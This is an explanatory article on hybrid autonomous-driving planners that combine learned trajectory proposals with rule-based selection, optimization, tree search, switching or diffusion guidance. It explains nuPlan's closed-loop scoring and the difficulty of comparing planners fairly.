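# Hybrid planners in autonomous driving: learned trajectories, rule-based refinement and the problem of fair comparison

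## What a driving planner does and how benchmarks score it

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. In most systems, perception software first turns camera images and lidar scans (distance measurements from laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, size, heading and speed. Forecasting software then predicts where those objects will be in the coming seconds. The planner uses the objects, the forecast, a map and a route to produce a trajectory, which is a planned sequence of positions, headings and speeds for the car. A controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The whole process repeats many times a second with new sensor data, so the car follows only the first fraction of a second of each trajectory before the next one replaces it.

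Engineers have long built planners by hand. They write a cost function, a formula that penalises things like harsh braking or passing too close to a cyclist, and use a search algorithm to find the trajectory with the lowest cost. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues explain in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, that this approach guarantees the search will converge on the best solution, but that writing a cost function that produces human-like driving takes a great deal of tuning. Engineers can instead train a neural network to imitate recordings of human driving. This avoids the tuning but gives up the formal guarantees, and the network can go wrong in situations that are rare in the recordings.

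A hybrid planner tries to get the benefits of both. Motional's *International Teams Advance AV Research in 2023 nuPlan Challenge* (2023), from the company that built nuPlan, uses the word for any combination of rule-based and learned methods, which is too loose for working out what each part contributes. A sharper definition starts from the trajectory that the car actually drives:

- A purely rule-based planner has no trained component.
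- A purely learned planner sends its network's trajectory to the controller with no hand-written checks or corrections at run time.
- In a hybrid planner, the driven trajectory depends on both a learned model and a rule layer, meaning hand-written code that selects, adjusts, rejects or replaces proposals. A proposal is one candidate trajectory, before anything has chosen or changed it.

A network trained with hand-written collision penalties is still purely learned if nothing corrects its output on the road. The controller doesn't count as a rule layer, since every planner needs a controller. A planner can be purely rule-based even if it relies on learned perception, because the label describes only the planner.

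### The Intelligent Driver Model

One hand-written formula turns up everywhere in this field, both inside planners and inside the simulators that test them. It is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which the traffic researchers Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing set out in 2000 in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. They wanted to reproduce motorway jams and had no interest in self-driving cars. The formula gives a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$ (how much faster the car is going than the vehicle ahead):

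$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,(1 - F - B), \qquad F = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad B = (s^*/s)^{2}, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The 1 inside the bracket makes the car accelerate, at a rate of at most $a$. The term $F$ cancels this acceleration as the car nears its desired speed $v_0$, and the exponent $\delta$ determines how late the acceleration tapers off. The term $B$ makes the car brake, and it grows quickly once the actual gap is smaller than the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap consists of a standstill distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in a safe time headway $T$, and an extra allowance for closing in on something slower, where $b$ is a comfortable deceleration.

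The IDM planner in Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* uses $s_0$ = 1 m, $T$ = 1.5 s, $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 3 m/s² and $\delta$ = 4. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m behind another car, on a road with a limit of 15 m/s. If the car ahead is also doing 10 m/s, the desired gap is 16 m and the planner accelerates gently, at about 0.16 m/s². If the car ahead is doing only 5 m/s, the desired gap grows to about 30 m and the planner brakes at about 1.5 m/s².

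Because the braking term is squared, the model produces no collisions on a single lane. Suppose the car is approaching a standing obstacle, and let $b_k$ be the constant deceleration that would just stop it in time. At reasonable speeds, the formula makes the car brake at roughly $b_k^2/b$. When the situation is comfortable ($b_k$ below $b$), this is softer than $b_k$, so the required deceleration rises towards $b$. In an emergency ($b_k$ above $b$), it is harder than $b_k$, so the required deceleration falls towards $b$.

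IDM only sets speed, so a planner that uses it needs a path from somewhere else. nuPlan's built-in IDM planner searches the map for a sequence of lanes leading to the goal, follows the centre line, and treats a red light as a stationary obstacle. If a double-parked van blocks the lane, it stops and waits. PDM-Closed, a stronger rule-based planner from 2023, generates 15 IDM proposals, simulates and scores them, and follows the one with the best score.

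### Open loop and closed loop

There are two basic ways to test a planner on recorded driving. In an open-loop test, the recording plays back unchanged. At each moment the planner outputs a trajectory, which the test compares with what the human driver did next, but the car follows the human's path regardless. In a closed-loop test, the planner's output moves the simulated car, so each output affects the situation the planner faces next.

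nuPlan includes both. Its open-loop score compares planned and human positions and headings up to 3, 5 and 8 seconds ahead. A plan that strays too far from the human path (more than 8 m within the first 5 seconds, for instance) counts as a miss, and a scenario with more than 30% misses scores zero. This is cheap and repeatable. It is also a poor guide to driving, as the baselines that Karnchanachari and colleagues ran on nuPlan make clear. On a scale from 0 to 1, the IDM planner scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.73 in closed loop with replayed traffic. UrbanDriver, a purely learned planner, scored 0.90 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop. The two tests put the planners in opposite orders.

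Part of the explanation is that small errors compound in closed loop. Suppose a network has learned to imitate human drivers and its plan is 20 cm too far to the left. In open loop this barely affects the score, because at the next step the car is back on the human's path. In closed loop the car ends up 20 cm to the left, where human drivers rarely were, so the network has seen few examples of how to get back. Its next plan is likely to be slightly worse, which puts the car in a still less familiar position. This drift away from the situations in the training data is called covariate shift. IDM doesn't have this problem because its formula works the same way wherever the car is.

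A second cause is the input the network receives. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained versions of one network on different inputs. When the input included the car's own motion over the past two seconds, the network scored 90 out of 100 in open loop but only 57 in closed loop with replayed traffic. When the only information about the car was its current position and heading, the network scored 81 in open loop and 86 in closed loop. Cheng, Chen and colleagues argue that in a recording, a car's recent motion predicts its next motion very well, so the network learns to continue whatever the car was doing instead of responding to the road. This shortcut raises the open-loop score, but in closed loop it leads the network to copy its own mistakes.

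Cheng and colleagues also tested the standard remedy for compounding errors, which is to nudge the car off its recorded position during training so that the network learns to recover. For the version given only position and heading, nudging alone raised the closed-loop score from 72 to 74. Nudging and then re-centring all the coordinates on the car's new position raised it to 86. Training can therefore reduce compounding error, and a purely learned planner doesn't have to drive as badly as the early baselines did.

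Open-loop tests also often penalise valid alternatives to what the human driver did, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. A planner loses points for going when the human waited, even if going would have been safe. Open-loop tests also can't show the trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car travels. Closed-loop results from *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, illustrate this trade-off. Two planners' driving scores differed by only 0.02, but one earned its score by driving more aggressively and the other by committing fewer infractions.

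Researchers have tried to improve open-loop testing with benchmarks such as NAVSIM, which scores each plan for collisions and progress as well as distance from the human path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, for the eight methods that had complete results on both. The rank correlation was 0.90, far higher than for plain distance errors, though some pairs of methods ranked in the opposite order on the two benchmarks. The collision part of the NAVSIM score correlated at only 0.45 with closed-loop results, against 0.83 for the progress part, because very cautious planners did well on NAVSIM but lost points in closed loop for driving slowly or running out of time. The sample is small, but it suggests that even a good open-loop score is weakest as evidence of safety, which is the main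 purpose of a rule layer.

### What happens in a nuPlan run

Most of the evidence on hybrid planners comes from nuPlan's closed-loop modes. The dataset holds about 1,300 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its makers extracted short scenarios of about seventy types from these recordings, such as left turns at junctions, lane changes, or waiting for a pedestrian to cross. Published tests mostly use the 14 types from the 2023 planning challenge. The recordings leave out night driving and heavy rain because those conditions would have degraded the labels.

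According to the official manual for nuPlan (2023), a run lasts up to 15 seconds and advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so the planner produces up to 150 trajectories. At each step it receives the current scene, up to two seconds of history, its route and a map, and it has one second to return a trajectory covering the next eight seconds. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller, then picks steering and acceleration commands by trading off deviation from the planned trajectory against the effort of correcting it. A kinematic bicycle model computes the car's next position from its speed and steering angle, treating the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel and ignoring tyre slip. Karnchanachari and colleagues required a controller partly to prevent cheating, since a planner could otherwise submit a path that no car could physically follow.

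The planner receives ground-truth perception, meaning the benchmark's own labelled objects, instead of camera images. It also receives a high-definition map that marks lanes, crosswalks and stop lines. The labels are not quite ground truth, because software produced them from the lidar recordings afterwards, but it used future as well as past frames, so they are much cleaner than what a car gets live. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic noise to the detections, UrbanDriver's score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The planner's input is also limited to what the recording car detected. As Dauner and colleagues note, an object that was hidden from the human driver can suddenly appear right in front of a simulated car that has taken a different path.

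In non-reactive mode, the other road users replay the recording whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind will drive into it. In reactive mode, IDM drives the other vehicles along their lanes, so the car behind slows down. Karnchanachari and colleagues judged pedestrians and cyclists too hard to model, so these still replay the recording, and concede that reactive mode may favour IDM-based planners, which share assumptions with the surrounding traffic. IDM traffic is also unrealistic because each car responds to the one ahead and ignores the adjacent lanes, as *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) describes.

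### How nuPlan turns a drive into a number

The closed-loop score for one scenario is a set of multipliers times a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \prod_{m} x_m \times \frac{5\,x_{\text{time to collision}} + 5\,x_{\text{progress}} + 4\,x_{\text{speed limit}} + 2\,x_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

Every $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the product runs over the four multipliers. The thresholds below come from the nuPlan manual.

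| Component | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | multiplier | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several objects; 0.5 for hitting one object, such as a cone; otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area | multiplier | 0 if a corner of the car goes more than 0.3 m outside; otherwise 1 |
| Driving direction | multiplier | 0 for more than 6 m against the traffic within a second; 0.5 for 2 to 6 m; otherwise 1 |
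| Making progress | multiplier | 0 for covering less than 20% of the human driver's distance along the route; otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision | weight 5 | 0 if it drops below 0.95 s; otherwise 1 |
| Progress | weight 5 | distance along the route as a share of the human driver's, capped at 1 |
| Speed limit | weight 4 | falls from 1 towards 0 with the size and duration of the speeding |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning rate all stay within limits; otherwise 0 |

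Time to collision here means the time until the car would hit something if everyone kept their present speed and heading. A collision is at-fault if the tested car hits something stationary, hits a moving road user with its front, or has a side collision while straddling lanes or crossing a junction. Being hit from behind by a replayed car doesn't count. Without that exemption, non-reactive mode would penalize any planner that drove more slowly than the human had.

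Here is one scenario, worked through. In 15 seconds the human driver covered 120 m, and the tested car covers 110 m, for a progress value of 0.92. Nothing else goes wrong. The weighted average is (5 + 4.6 + 4 + 2) / 16, and the score is 97.5. Now change one thing at a time:

- The car drives 1 m/s over the limit for three seconds. The speed-limit value falls to 0.91, and the score is 95.3.
- The car brakes for a moment at 4.3 m/s², just past the limit of 4.05. Comfort is all or nothing, so this costs the full 12.5 points, and the score is 85.
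- Time to collision dips to 0.9 s. The score is 66.3.
- The car clips a traffic cone. The score halves, to 48.8.
- The car hits another vehicle and is at fault. The score is 0.

The collision rule doesn't account for severity, so a gentle bump in a queue and a crash at 50 km/h both score zero. The penalty for slow progress is fairly small. A car that covers only half of the human driver's distance but does everything else perfectly still scores 84.

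A planner's final score is the unweighted average of its scores on all scenarios in the test set. Papers commonly use three test sets. Val14 has 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan's validation data, with up to 100 from each of the 14 types. Test14, also called Test14-random, has 20 randomly chosen scenarios of each type from the test data. Test14-hard has the 20 scenarios of each type on which PDM-Closed did worst, out of 100 that it drove.

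Averaging makes crashes hard to see. On Val14, a single crash in a scenario that would otherwise have scored 97.5 lowers the final score by less than 0.1. About eight comfort faults in other scenarios lower it by the same amount, so a planner could crash ten more times than its rival and still match its score by avoiding comfort faults in 78 other scenarios. A one-point gap between two planners therefore may or may not reflect a real difference in safety. The separate collision figures show whether it does, when papers report them.

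Even recorded human driving scores below 100 on nuPlan, so 100 is not the natural reference point for a planner. Cheng and colleagues ran the human drivers' recorded trajectories through nuPlan's controller. On Test14 these scored 94 in non-reactive mode and 76 in reactive mode, and on Test14-hard they scored 86 and 69. Some of the loss occurs because the controller doesn't track the path perfectly. With perfect tracking, the non-reactive score on Test14 rises to 97. Human drivers also lose points because they often exceed the speed limit. But perfect tracking raises the reactive score on Test14 only to 77. The most likely reason is that the human was responding to where the other cars really were, and IDM has moved them. A planner that scores 80 in reactive mode therefore outscores the recorded human, but this doesn't show that it drives better.

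## Ways of joining a learned model to rules, and the reasons given for each

A network trained on recordings of human driving can propose much of what people do, such as overtaking, edging around a parked car or waiting for a gap. But nothing guarantees that any proposal is safe, and small errors compound once the network is driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with PDM-Open, a small network whose only inputs are the lane's centre line and the car's recent motion. In one nuPlan scenario, it was extrapolating its own errors after half a second of closed-loop driving, and the car eventually left the road.

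An engineer can read a rule, test it and predict what it will do, but a rule only covers situations that someone anticipated. nuPlan's IDM planner, for example, gets stuck behind a double-parked van because it has no rule for driving around it.

The usual argument for a hybrid planner is that the network supplies the options and the rules catch the bad ones. This makes sense, but how much safety it adds depends on what the rule layer can do with a bad proposal.

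### What a rule layer can't fix

The simplest rule layer picks one of the network's proposals and changes nothing. If $Q(\tau)$ is how good a trajectory really is, and $\tau^*$ is the one that the rules pick from $K$ proposals, then

$$Q(\tau^*) \le \max_{i=1,\dots,K} Q(\tau_i)$$

When the rules can only choose among the network's proposals, they cannot prevent a crash if every proposal leads to one. Generating more proposals helps less than one might expect, because they all come from one network looking at one scene. If 20 proposals each failed independently one time in ten, all 20 would fail together once in $10^{20}$ tries. But if the network misreads a construction zone as open road, it probably does so in all 20.

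A collision check is only as reliable as the forecast it uses. If the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and starts to brake at 3 m/s², a forecast that assumes constant speed puts it 20 m further on after two seconds, when it has covered only 14 m. After four seconds the forecast distance is 40 m, but the car has stopped after about 17 m. Frequent replanning corrects much of this error, because the planner receives the car's lower speed a tenth of a second later. Replanning can't undo a commitment, such as a turn across oncoming traffic that the planner's own car has already begun.

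A poor forecast also does more damage as the number of proposals grows. Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-ASSIST*, gave the rule-based planner PDM-Closed 8,505 proposals per step instead of its usual 15, by varying the gaps, headways and acceleration limits as well as the speeds and offsets. Its nuPlan score fell from 92.5 to 77.8. They suspect the constant-velocity forecast was the cause. Consistent with this, the car made more progress, but the share of scenarios with an acceptable time to collision dropped from 93% to 63%. With thousands of options, some will look safe only because the forecast is wrong about them, and a planner that always picks the highest-scoring option tends to choose those.

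Some rule layers adjust the proposal instead of just judging it. This gets around the first limit, since the result can be better than anything the network proposed, but it can also be worse. Suppose that passing a parked car safely means moving 1.2 m to the left, and the network proposes exactly that. An optimizer then minimises a cost with one term for straying from the lane centre and one for coming too close to the parked car, where $y$ is the shift to the left (up to 1.2 m):

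$$\text{cost}(y) = w_c\,y^2 + w_o\,(1.2 - y)^2$$

The minimum is at $y = 1.2\,w_o/(w_c + w_o)$. With equal weights, the optimizer moves the car back to 0.6 m, half the distance it needs. Even with $w_o$ nine times as large as $w_c$, the car ends at 1.08 m. A hard constraint would avoid the compromise, but in a narrow street the optimizer might then find no solution.

In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with flexible guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) object to the approach as a whole. They argue that planners which refine or filter a network's output with rules take on the limits of rule-based planning, and so have in some sense "failed their initial purpose" of replacing rules with learning. This objection seems strongest against rule layers that rewrite the plan. A rule layer that only discards proposals can't make the car drive in a way the network didn't suggest,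 although a hand-written score may still favour the most conventional option. The objection also assumes that the purpose was to get rid of rules, but an engineer may want them as an independent check on the network.

Zheng and colleagues' network, Diffusion Planner, drives well without rules, but adding a rule layer still raised its scores on all three nuPlan test sets. They also concede that learned planners are weak at large sideways movements, mostly because the training data consists largely of driving straight ahead. Rule-based planners handle these movements better because they have a reference path to follow.

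### PDM-Closed step by step

Most of the rule layers below reuse parts of PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues built on IDM. At every step it does the following:

1. **Find the centre line.** A graph search over the map finds a sequence of lanes along the route, and the planner extracts their centre lines.
2. **Forecast.** The planner assumes that every other road user keeps its present speed and heading for the next 8 seconds.
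3. **Generate proposals.** It runs IDM with five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) along three paths: the centre line, and lines 1 m to either side. That makes 15 proposals, each 4 seconds long.
4. **Simulate.** It runs each proposal through the same kind of controller and bicycle model that nuPlan uses, to work out where the car would really go.
5. **Score.** It scores each simulated drive for traffic rules, progress and comfort, with a formula much like nuPlan's own.
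6. **Select, or brake.** It takes the proposal with the highest score and extends it to 8 seconds with IDM. If it expects even this one to collide within 2 seconds, it replaces it with an emergency stop.

The planner uses five target speeds because, while tuning IDM, Dauner and colleagues found that any single one made the car too aggressive in some scenarios or too slow in others. With a limit of 15 m/s, it compares 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 m/s and can change its choice ten times a second. The simulation step matters because a controller never tracks a plan perfectly, so a plan that narrowly clears a cyclist may not do so once the controller cuts the corner. When Dauner and colleagues removed parts one at a time, the reactive score fell most without the crude forecast, by six points, compared with four without the range of speeds and three without the sideways offsets.

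PDM-Closed can make an emergency stop instead of following its best proposal. But stopping is a poor response when another vehicle is about to hit the car from the side, and the trigger depends on the same forecast as the rest of the planner.

The offsets also limit what PDM-Closed can do. A nuPlan car is 2.3 m wide. In a lane 3.6 m wide, moving 1 m to the left leaves 1.65 m free on the right, which is enough to pass a cyclist or a badly parked car but not a van stopped in the middle of the lane. PDM-Closed also never changes lanes. Dauner and colleagues explain that their attempts to add lane changes often led to collisions while the car was between two lanes. Most hybrid designs aim to overcome these limits.

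### Selection without alteration

The most conservative way to add a network is to let it replace step 3 and keep the rest. Cheng, Chen and Chen (2024), in *PLUTO*, do roughly this. Their network combines each nearby lane centre line with 12 learned patterns of speeding up and slowing down, so four nearby centre lines yield 48 proposals. It gives each one a confidence score, and it also forecasts the movement of every other road user. PLUTO then proceeds as follows:

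1. Keep the 20 proposals with the highest confidence.
2. Simulate each one with an LQR controller and a bicycle model, as PDM-Closed does.
3. Give each simulated drive a rule score for progress, comfort and traffic rules, using the network's forecasts to work out time to collision and to exclude at-fault collisions.
4. Add the two scores and return the proposal with the highest total, exactly as the network produced it:

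$$\pi = \pi_{\text{rule}} + \alpha\,\pi_0$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the network's confidence and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight, set to 0.3.

In this example of the formula, the car is behind a slow van and the network proposes three options: overtake on the left, follow the van, or brake hard. The numbers are made up, but the rule score uses the weights that *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists for PDM-Closed's score: 5 for time to collision, 4 for progress, and 1 each for the speed limit and comfort. The weighted sum is divided by 11, and a forecast at-fault collision sets the whole score to 0.

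| Proposal | Confidence | Time to collision | Progress | Speed limit | Comfort | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake, with a fast car in the left lane | 0.70 | forecast collision | – | – | – | 0 | 0.21 |
| Overtake, with the left lane empty | 0.70 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Follow the van | 0.20 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Brake hard | 0.10 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

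If there is a fast car in the left lane, overtaking scores 0.21 and the planner follows the van, even though the network gave overtaking a confidence of 70%. Confidence can add at most 0.3 to the total, so a proposal with a forecast collision loses to a decent alternative even at full confidence.

If the left lane is empty, the rules score following the van slightly higher than overtaking it, 0.85 to 0.84, because overtaking is a little rough. The confidence term reverses this and the car overtakes. Cheng and colleagues, the PLUTO team, include the term for this kind of case. They argue that a hand-written score can't represent every scenario accurately, and that a learned score adapts to the scene. In their tests, the rule score alone did worse than the two scores combined.

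Suppose the fast car is there, but the forecast wrongly shows it slowing down. The rule layer then scores overtaking as if the lane were empty, at 1.05, and the planner's car pulls out and crashes, even though the rule layer's arithmetic is correct.

The last possibility is that all three proposals lead to a forecast collision. The formula would then rank them by confidence alone and select the overtaking one, while excluding colliding proposals would leave nothing to choose from. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle scenarios in which every proposal is unusable. Their printed algorithm has no branch for this case, but they attribute a drop in comfort to more emergency stops triggered by a "safety checker", so PLUTO evidently has some fallback that does more than select a proposal.

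The PLUTO paper describes its rule layer as "a lower-bound safety assurance". A wrong forecast can still let a dangerous proposal through, so this isn't a bound in the mathematical sense. The layer is better thought of as a second check, though not a fully independent one, since the forecasts come from the same network as the proposals. PDM-Closed's constant-velocity forecast is cruder, but its errors are unrelated to the network's. PLUTO scored slightly higher with the learned forecast.

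### Adding variants and scoring again

A selector's proposals may all be bad, and one remedy is to add some that don't come from the network. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Motion Planners with Mixture of Experts for Autonomous Driving*, do this for a network that outputs a single trajectory. They shift that trajectory's path by −1, 0 and 1 m and add the route's centre line as a fourth path. Combining these four paths with PDM-Closed's five target speeds gives 20 candidates, and the network's original output makes 21. A controller tracks all of them, and the planner scores the results as PDM-Closed does.

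The stated reason is that the controller makes tracking errors, so the car doesn't drive quite what the network planned, and one of the variants may turn out better once the controller has executed it. Zheng and colleagues attached the same module to Diffusion Planner without retuning it. They did change the network's settings to make its output less random, because they found that steadier trajectories improved the rule layer's judgements.

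The module protects against more than tracking errors. Five of the 21 candidates follow the centre line and do not depend on the network, so they amount to a small version of PDM-Closed. If the network's trajectory heads for the kerb, the planner can drop it and follow the lane. However, the final result no longer shows how good the network is, because a high score might mean either that the network drives well or that the module often ignores it. Counting how often each kind of candidate wins, or testing the network alone, would show which is true.

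### Numerical optimization

A selector compares a fixed list of trajectories, whereas an optimizer starts from one and keeps changing it to reduce a cost function. Alipour Sormoli, Koufos and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Hybrid Motion Planning Methods for Automated Driving Systems* that searching all possible trajectories takes too long, but an optimizer that starts from a feasible one only has to search nearby. They use "hybrid" for any mix of planning techniques, so in their examples the starting point can come from a sampling method that involves no learning, but the same reasoning applies when a network supplies it.

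The network in Huang, Liu and Lv's *GameFormer* (2023) jointly predicts the trajectories of the car and its neighbours. It revises each trajectory over several rounds, using the others' trajectories from the round before. It produces several joint futures, and a learned scorer picks the most likely, which supplies both the initial plan and the forecasts. On nuPlan, the planner first finds candidate paths along the route, then queries the network and projects its plan onto a reference path so that the car stays on the road. Finally, a nonlinear optimizer adjusts the motion along that path, using a hand-written cost and the forecasts.

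The optimizer starts from the network's initial plan and uses its forecasts of where obstacles will be, so the quality of the final plan depends on both. An optimizer of this kind finds a local minimum, and going before an oncoming car and going after it are separate minima. If the initial plan is near the wrong one, small adjustments won't reach the other. In tests on another dataset, the refinement step also made the results much less sensitive to the random seed used in training.

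Zheng and colleagues' objection applies best here. The optimizer can change any part of the speed profile, so the driving style depends as much on the cost function as on the network. They describe GameFormer as overly reliant on its rules, and their tests without the optimizer support this.

### Tree search

In *HYPE*, Yu, Jordan and colleagues (2025) aim for a middle ground between picking from a short list of proposals and optimizing over everything. They argue that planners that build their first proposals from centre lines and fixed speeds often get stuck in local minima, because the proposals are too alike and extend only a short way ahead. They also argue that a cost function takes a lot of tuning if it has to describe good driving in full, but can be very simple if the proposals already contain human-like behaviour.

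HYPE's network produces three proposals for the next 3 seconds. For each one, a second network forecasts the probability that another road user will occupy each cell of a 400 by 400 grid at each moment, with cells 25 cm wide. This forecast depends on the proposal, so it may show others slowing down if the car pulls out and carrying on if it waits. The forecasts in PDM-Closed and PLUTO do not depend on the proposal.

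The planner then runs Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became well known through game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a possible state of the car, and each branch is a choice of acceleration and steering. One iteration has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, move to the child node with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q}{V} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln V_{\text{parent}}}{V}}$$

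where $Q$ is the total reward collected through that child, $V$ and $V_{\text{parent}}$ count the visits to the child and its parent, and $c$ is about 1.41.

2. **Expansion.** Add a new child by changing the proposal's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² or its steering angle by up to 0.1 radians.
3. **Simulation.** Drive on from there with a bicycle model, following the proposal with a little random noise, and compute the cost.
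4. **Backpropagation.** Update the rewards of all the nodes on the way back to the root.

The first term in the formula favours choices with a high average reward, and the second favours choices that the search has hardly tried. Suppose a node has had 100 visits. One child has an average reward of 0.8 from 60 visits, and another has 0.6 from 5. The formula gives them values of 1.19 and 1.96, so the search tries the second child next. HYPE runs 200 iterations for each proposal. It also limits the number of children to twice the square root of a node's visits, so a node with 25 visits can have at most 10.

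HYPE's cost function has only two terms, the probability that the area under the car is occupied and the car's distance from the proposal. It uses the worst moment of the trajectory instead of the average, so that one dangerous tenth of a second isn't averaged out by 29 safe ones.

The settings suggest that the search can shift the car much further sideways than along its path. Changing the acceleration by 0.5 m/s² for 3 seconds moves the car by only 2.25 m, while changing the steering angle by 0.1 radians at 10 m/s, with the nuPlan car's wheelbase, moves it sideways by about 1.6 m within the first second. The search can therefore find a swerve that the network missed, but it can't turn a proposal to keep going into an emergency stop, so a stop must already be among the three proposals. The penalty for straying from the proposal also limits the search, which is a problem only when the network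 is wrong.

The other drawback is speed. With three proposals, one planning step takes 0.66 seconds, which is within nuPlan's one-second limit but more than six times too slow for a car that replans ten times a second. Yu and colleagues suggest drawing the grids faster on a graphics processor. That would save about 0.13 seconds, but the tree search alone takes 0.40 seconds.

### Switching between planners

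All of the designs so far run the network at every step. Another design uses a rule-based planner for routine driving and calls on a learned model only when that planner performs poorly. This saves computing time and keeps the network's mistakes out of routine driving, but it is hard to know when to switch.

LLM-Assist, a planner by Sharan and colleagues, uses PDM-Closed's scores to decide when to query a large language model. If the best of the 15 proposals scores below set thresholds on measures such as collision risk and comfort, the planner sends the model a text description of the scene, with positions, headings, speeds, lanes and the scores so far. In one version, the model returns a trajectory as a list of coordinates. In the other, it returns new settings for PDM-Closed, such as the sideways offset, the share of the speed limit, the gap to the car ahead or the maximum braking, and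 PDM-Closed uses them to generate and score new proposals. If the score is still too low, the planner queries the model again, and when it reaches the maximum number of queries it uses the best result so far.

The version that changes settings did slightly better than PDM-Closed alone, and the version that writes trajectories did worse. That is what one would expect, since a language model may be good at judgements such as deciding that the car should move 2.5 m over to get around an obstacle, but it was not built to write 8 seconds of smooth, driveable coordinates, which IDM does reliably.

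The alarm only works if PDM-Closed can predict its own failures. Sharan and colleagues tested this by comparing the lowest score it predicted during each scenario with the score it actually received, and found the prediction fairly reliable. But the prediction depends on the constant-velocity forecast. If a waiting car is about to pull out, PDM-Closed forecasts that the car will stay put and predicts a high score, so the alarm isn't triggered.

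Fan and colleagues' SAH-Drive switches between PDM-Closed and a small diffusion model that generates trajectories. PDM-Closed runs often and the diffusion model less often. A controller simulation and the same scoring formula apply to both, so the scores are comparable. Two thresholds sort each planner's best score into excellent, ordinary or poor, and the choice then depends on three mechanisms:

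- **Current scores.** If one planner is poor and the other isn't, take the other. If both are poor, take the diffusion model, so that it can look for a way out.
- **Recent history.** If PDM-Closed has been excellent for several steps in a row, go back to it. If the diffusion model has had low scores for several steps, treat the car as trapped, for example behind a stopped vehicle, and keep using the diffusion model to look for an opening.
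- **A running weight for each planner.** If neither planner is poor, take the one with the higher weight.

The running weight borrows a formula from neuroscience, where the timing of signals strengthens or weakens the connection between two nerve cells. SAH-Drive replaces timing with scores. If $s$ is a planner's score and $s_1$ is the threshold for excellent, the weight changes at each update by

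$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A^+\, e^{-1/((s - s_1)\,\tau^+)} & s > s_1 \\ -A^-\, e^{-1/((s_1 - s)\,\tau^-)} & s < s_1 \end{cases}$$

where $A^+$, $A^-$, $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ are constants. With $A^+ = 1$ and $\tau^+ = 10$, for instance, a score 0.1 above the threshold adds 0.37 to the weight, and a score 0.01 above it adds almost nothing. Leaving aside the biology, this is a memory that rewards clear successes and ignores marginal ones, which should keep the car from flipping between planners over trivial differences.

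Preferring the diffusion model when both scores are poor is debatable. A bolder planner helps if the scores are low because the car is stuck, but not if they are low because the scene is dangerous. Fan and colleagues report that diffusion-based driving is good at overtaking and bad at handling pedestrians who step out suddenly, so this default has a drawback that they have partly measured themselves.

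To constrain the diffusion model, SAH-Drive blends the model's best proposal with PDM-Closed's, weighting each exponentially by its score. If the sensitivity constant is 10 and the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the better proposal gets 73% of the weight. A well-known hazard of averaging is that two safe trajectories can produce an unsafe one. If one proposal stops behind a van and the other passes it 3 m to the left, the blend may hit the van's rear corner, so it needs its own collision check.

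The learned model's share of the driving varies a lot from scene to scene. In the two runs that Fan and colleagues timed, it controlled the car for 7% of an ordinary drive through a junction and 43% of an overtaking manoeuvre.

### Rules inside a diffusion sampler

Diffusion Planner, by Zheng and colleagues, can use rules without a separate layer after the network. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators. In training, the network learns to remove noise from trajectories. To plan, it starts from random noise and removes it over about ten steps, producing a trajectory for the car and forecasts for its nearest neighbours.

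Each step follows a gradient, the direction in which the noisy trajectory becomes more like human driving. Guidance adds a second gradient from a hand-written energy function $\mathcal{E}$, which is large when the trajectory does something undesirable:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) \approx \nabla \log q_t(x_t) - \nabla\, \mathcal{E}\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy trajectory, $q_t$ is the distribution that the network has learned, $p_t$ is the guided distribution, and $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's current estimate of the finished trajectory. The planner has to evaluate the energy on this estimate because a half-finished trajectory is too noisy to check for collisions. Zheng and colleagues wrote energy functions for keeping a distance from other vehicles, staying on the road, holding a target speed and keeping the ride comfortable. Engineers can combine these functions or switch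 them off without retraining the network.

Guidance is attractive because it applies the rules while the network is still generating the trajectory. A selector can only reject a plan that passes too close to a cyclist, whereas guidance moves the plan away from the cyclist while the network keeps the rest of it similar to normal driving.

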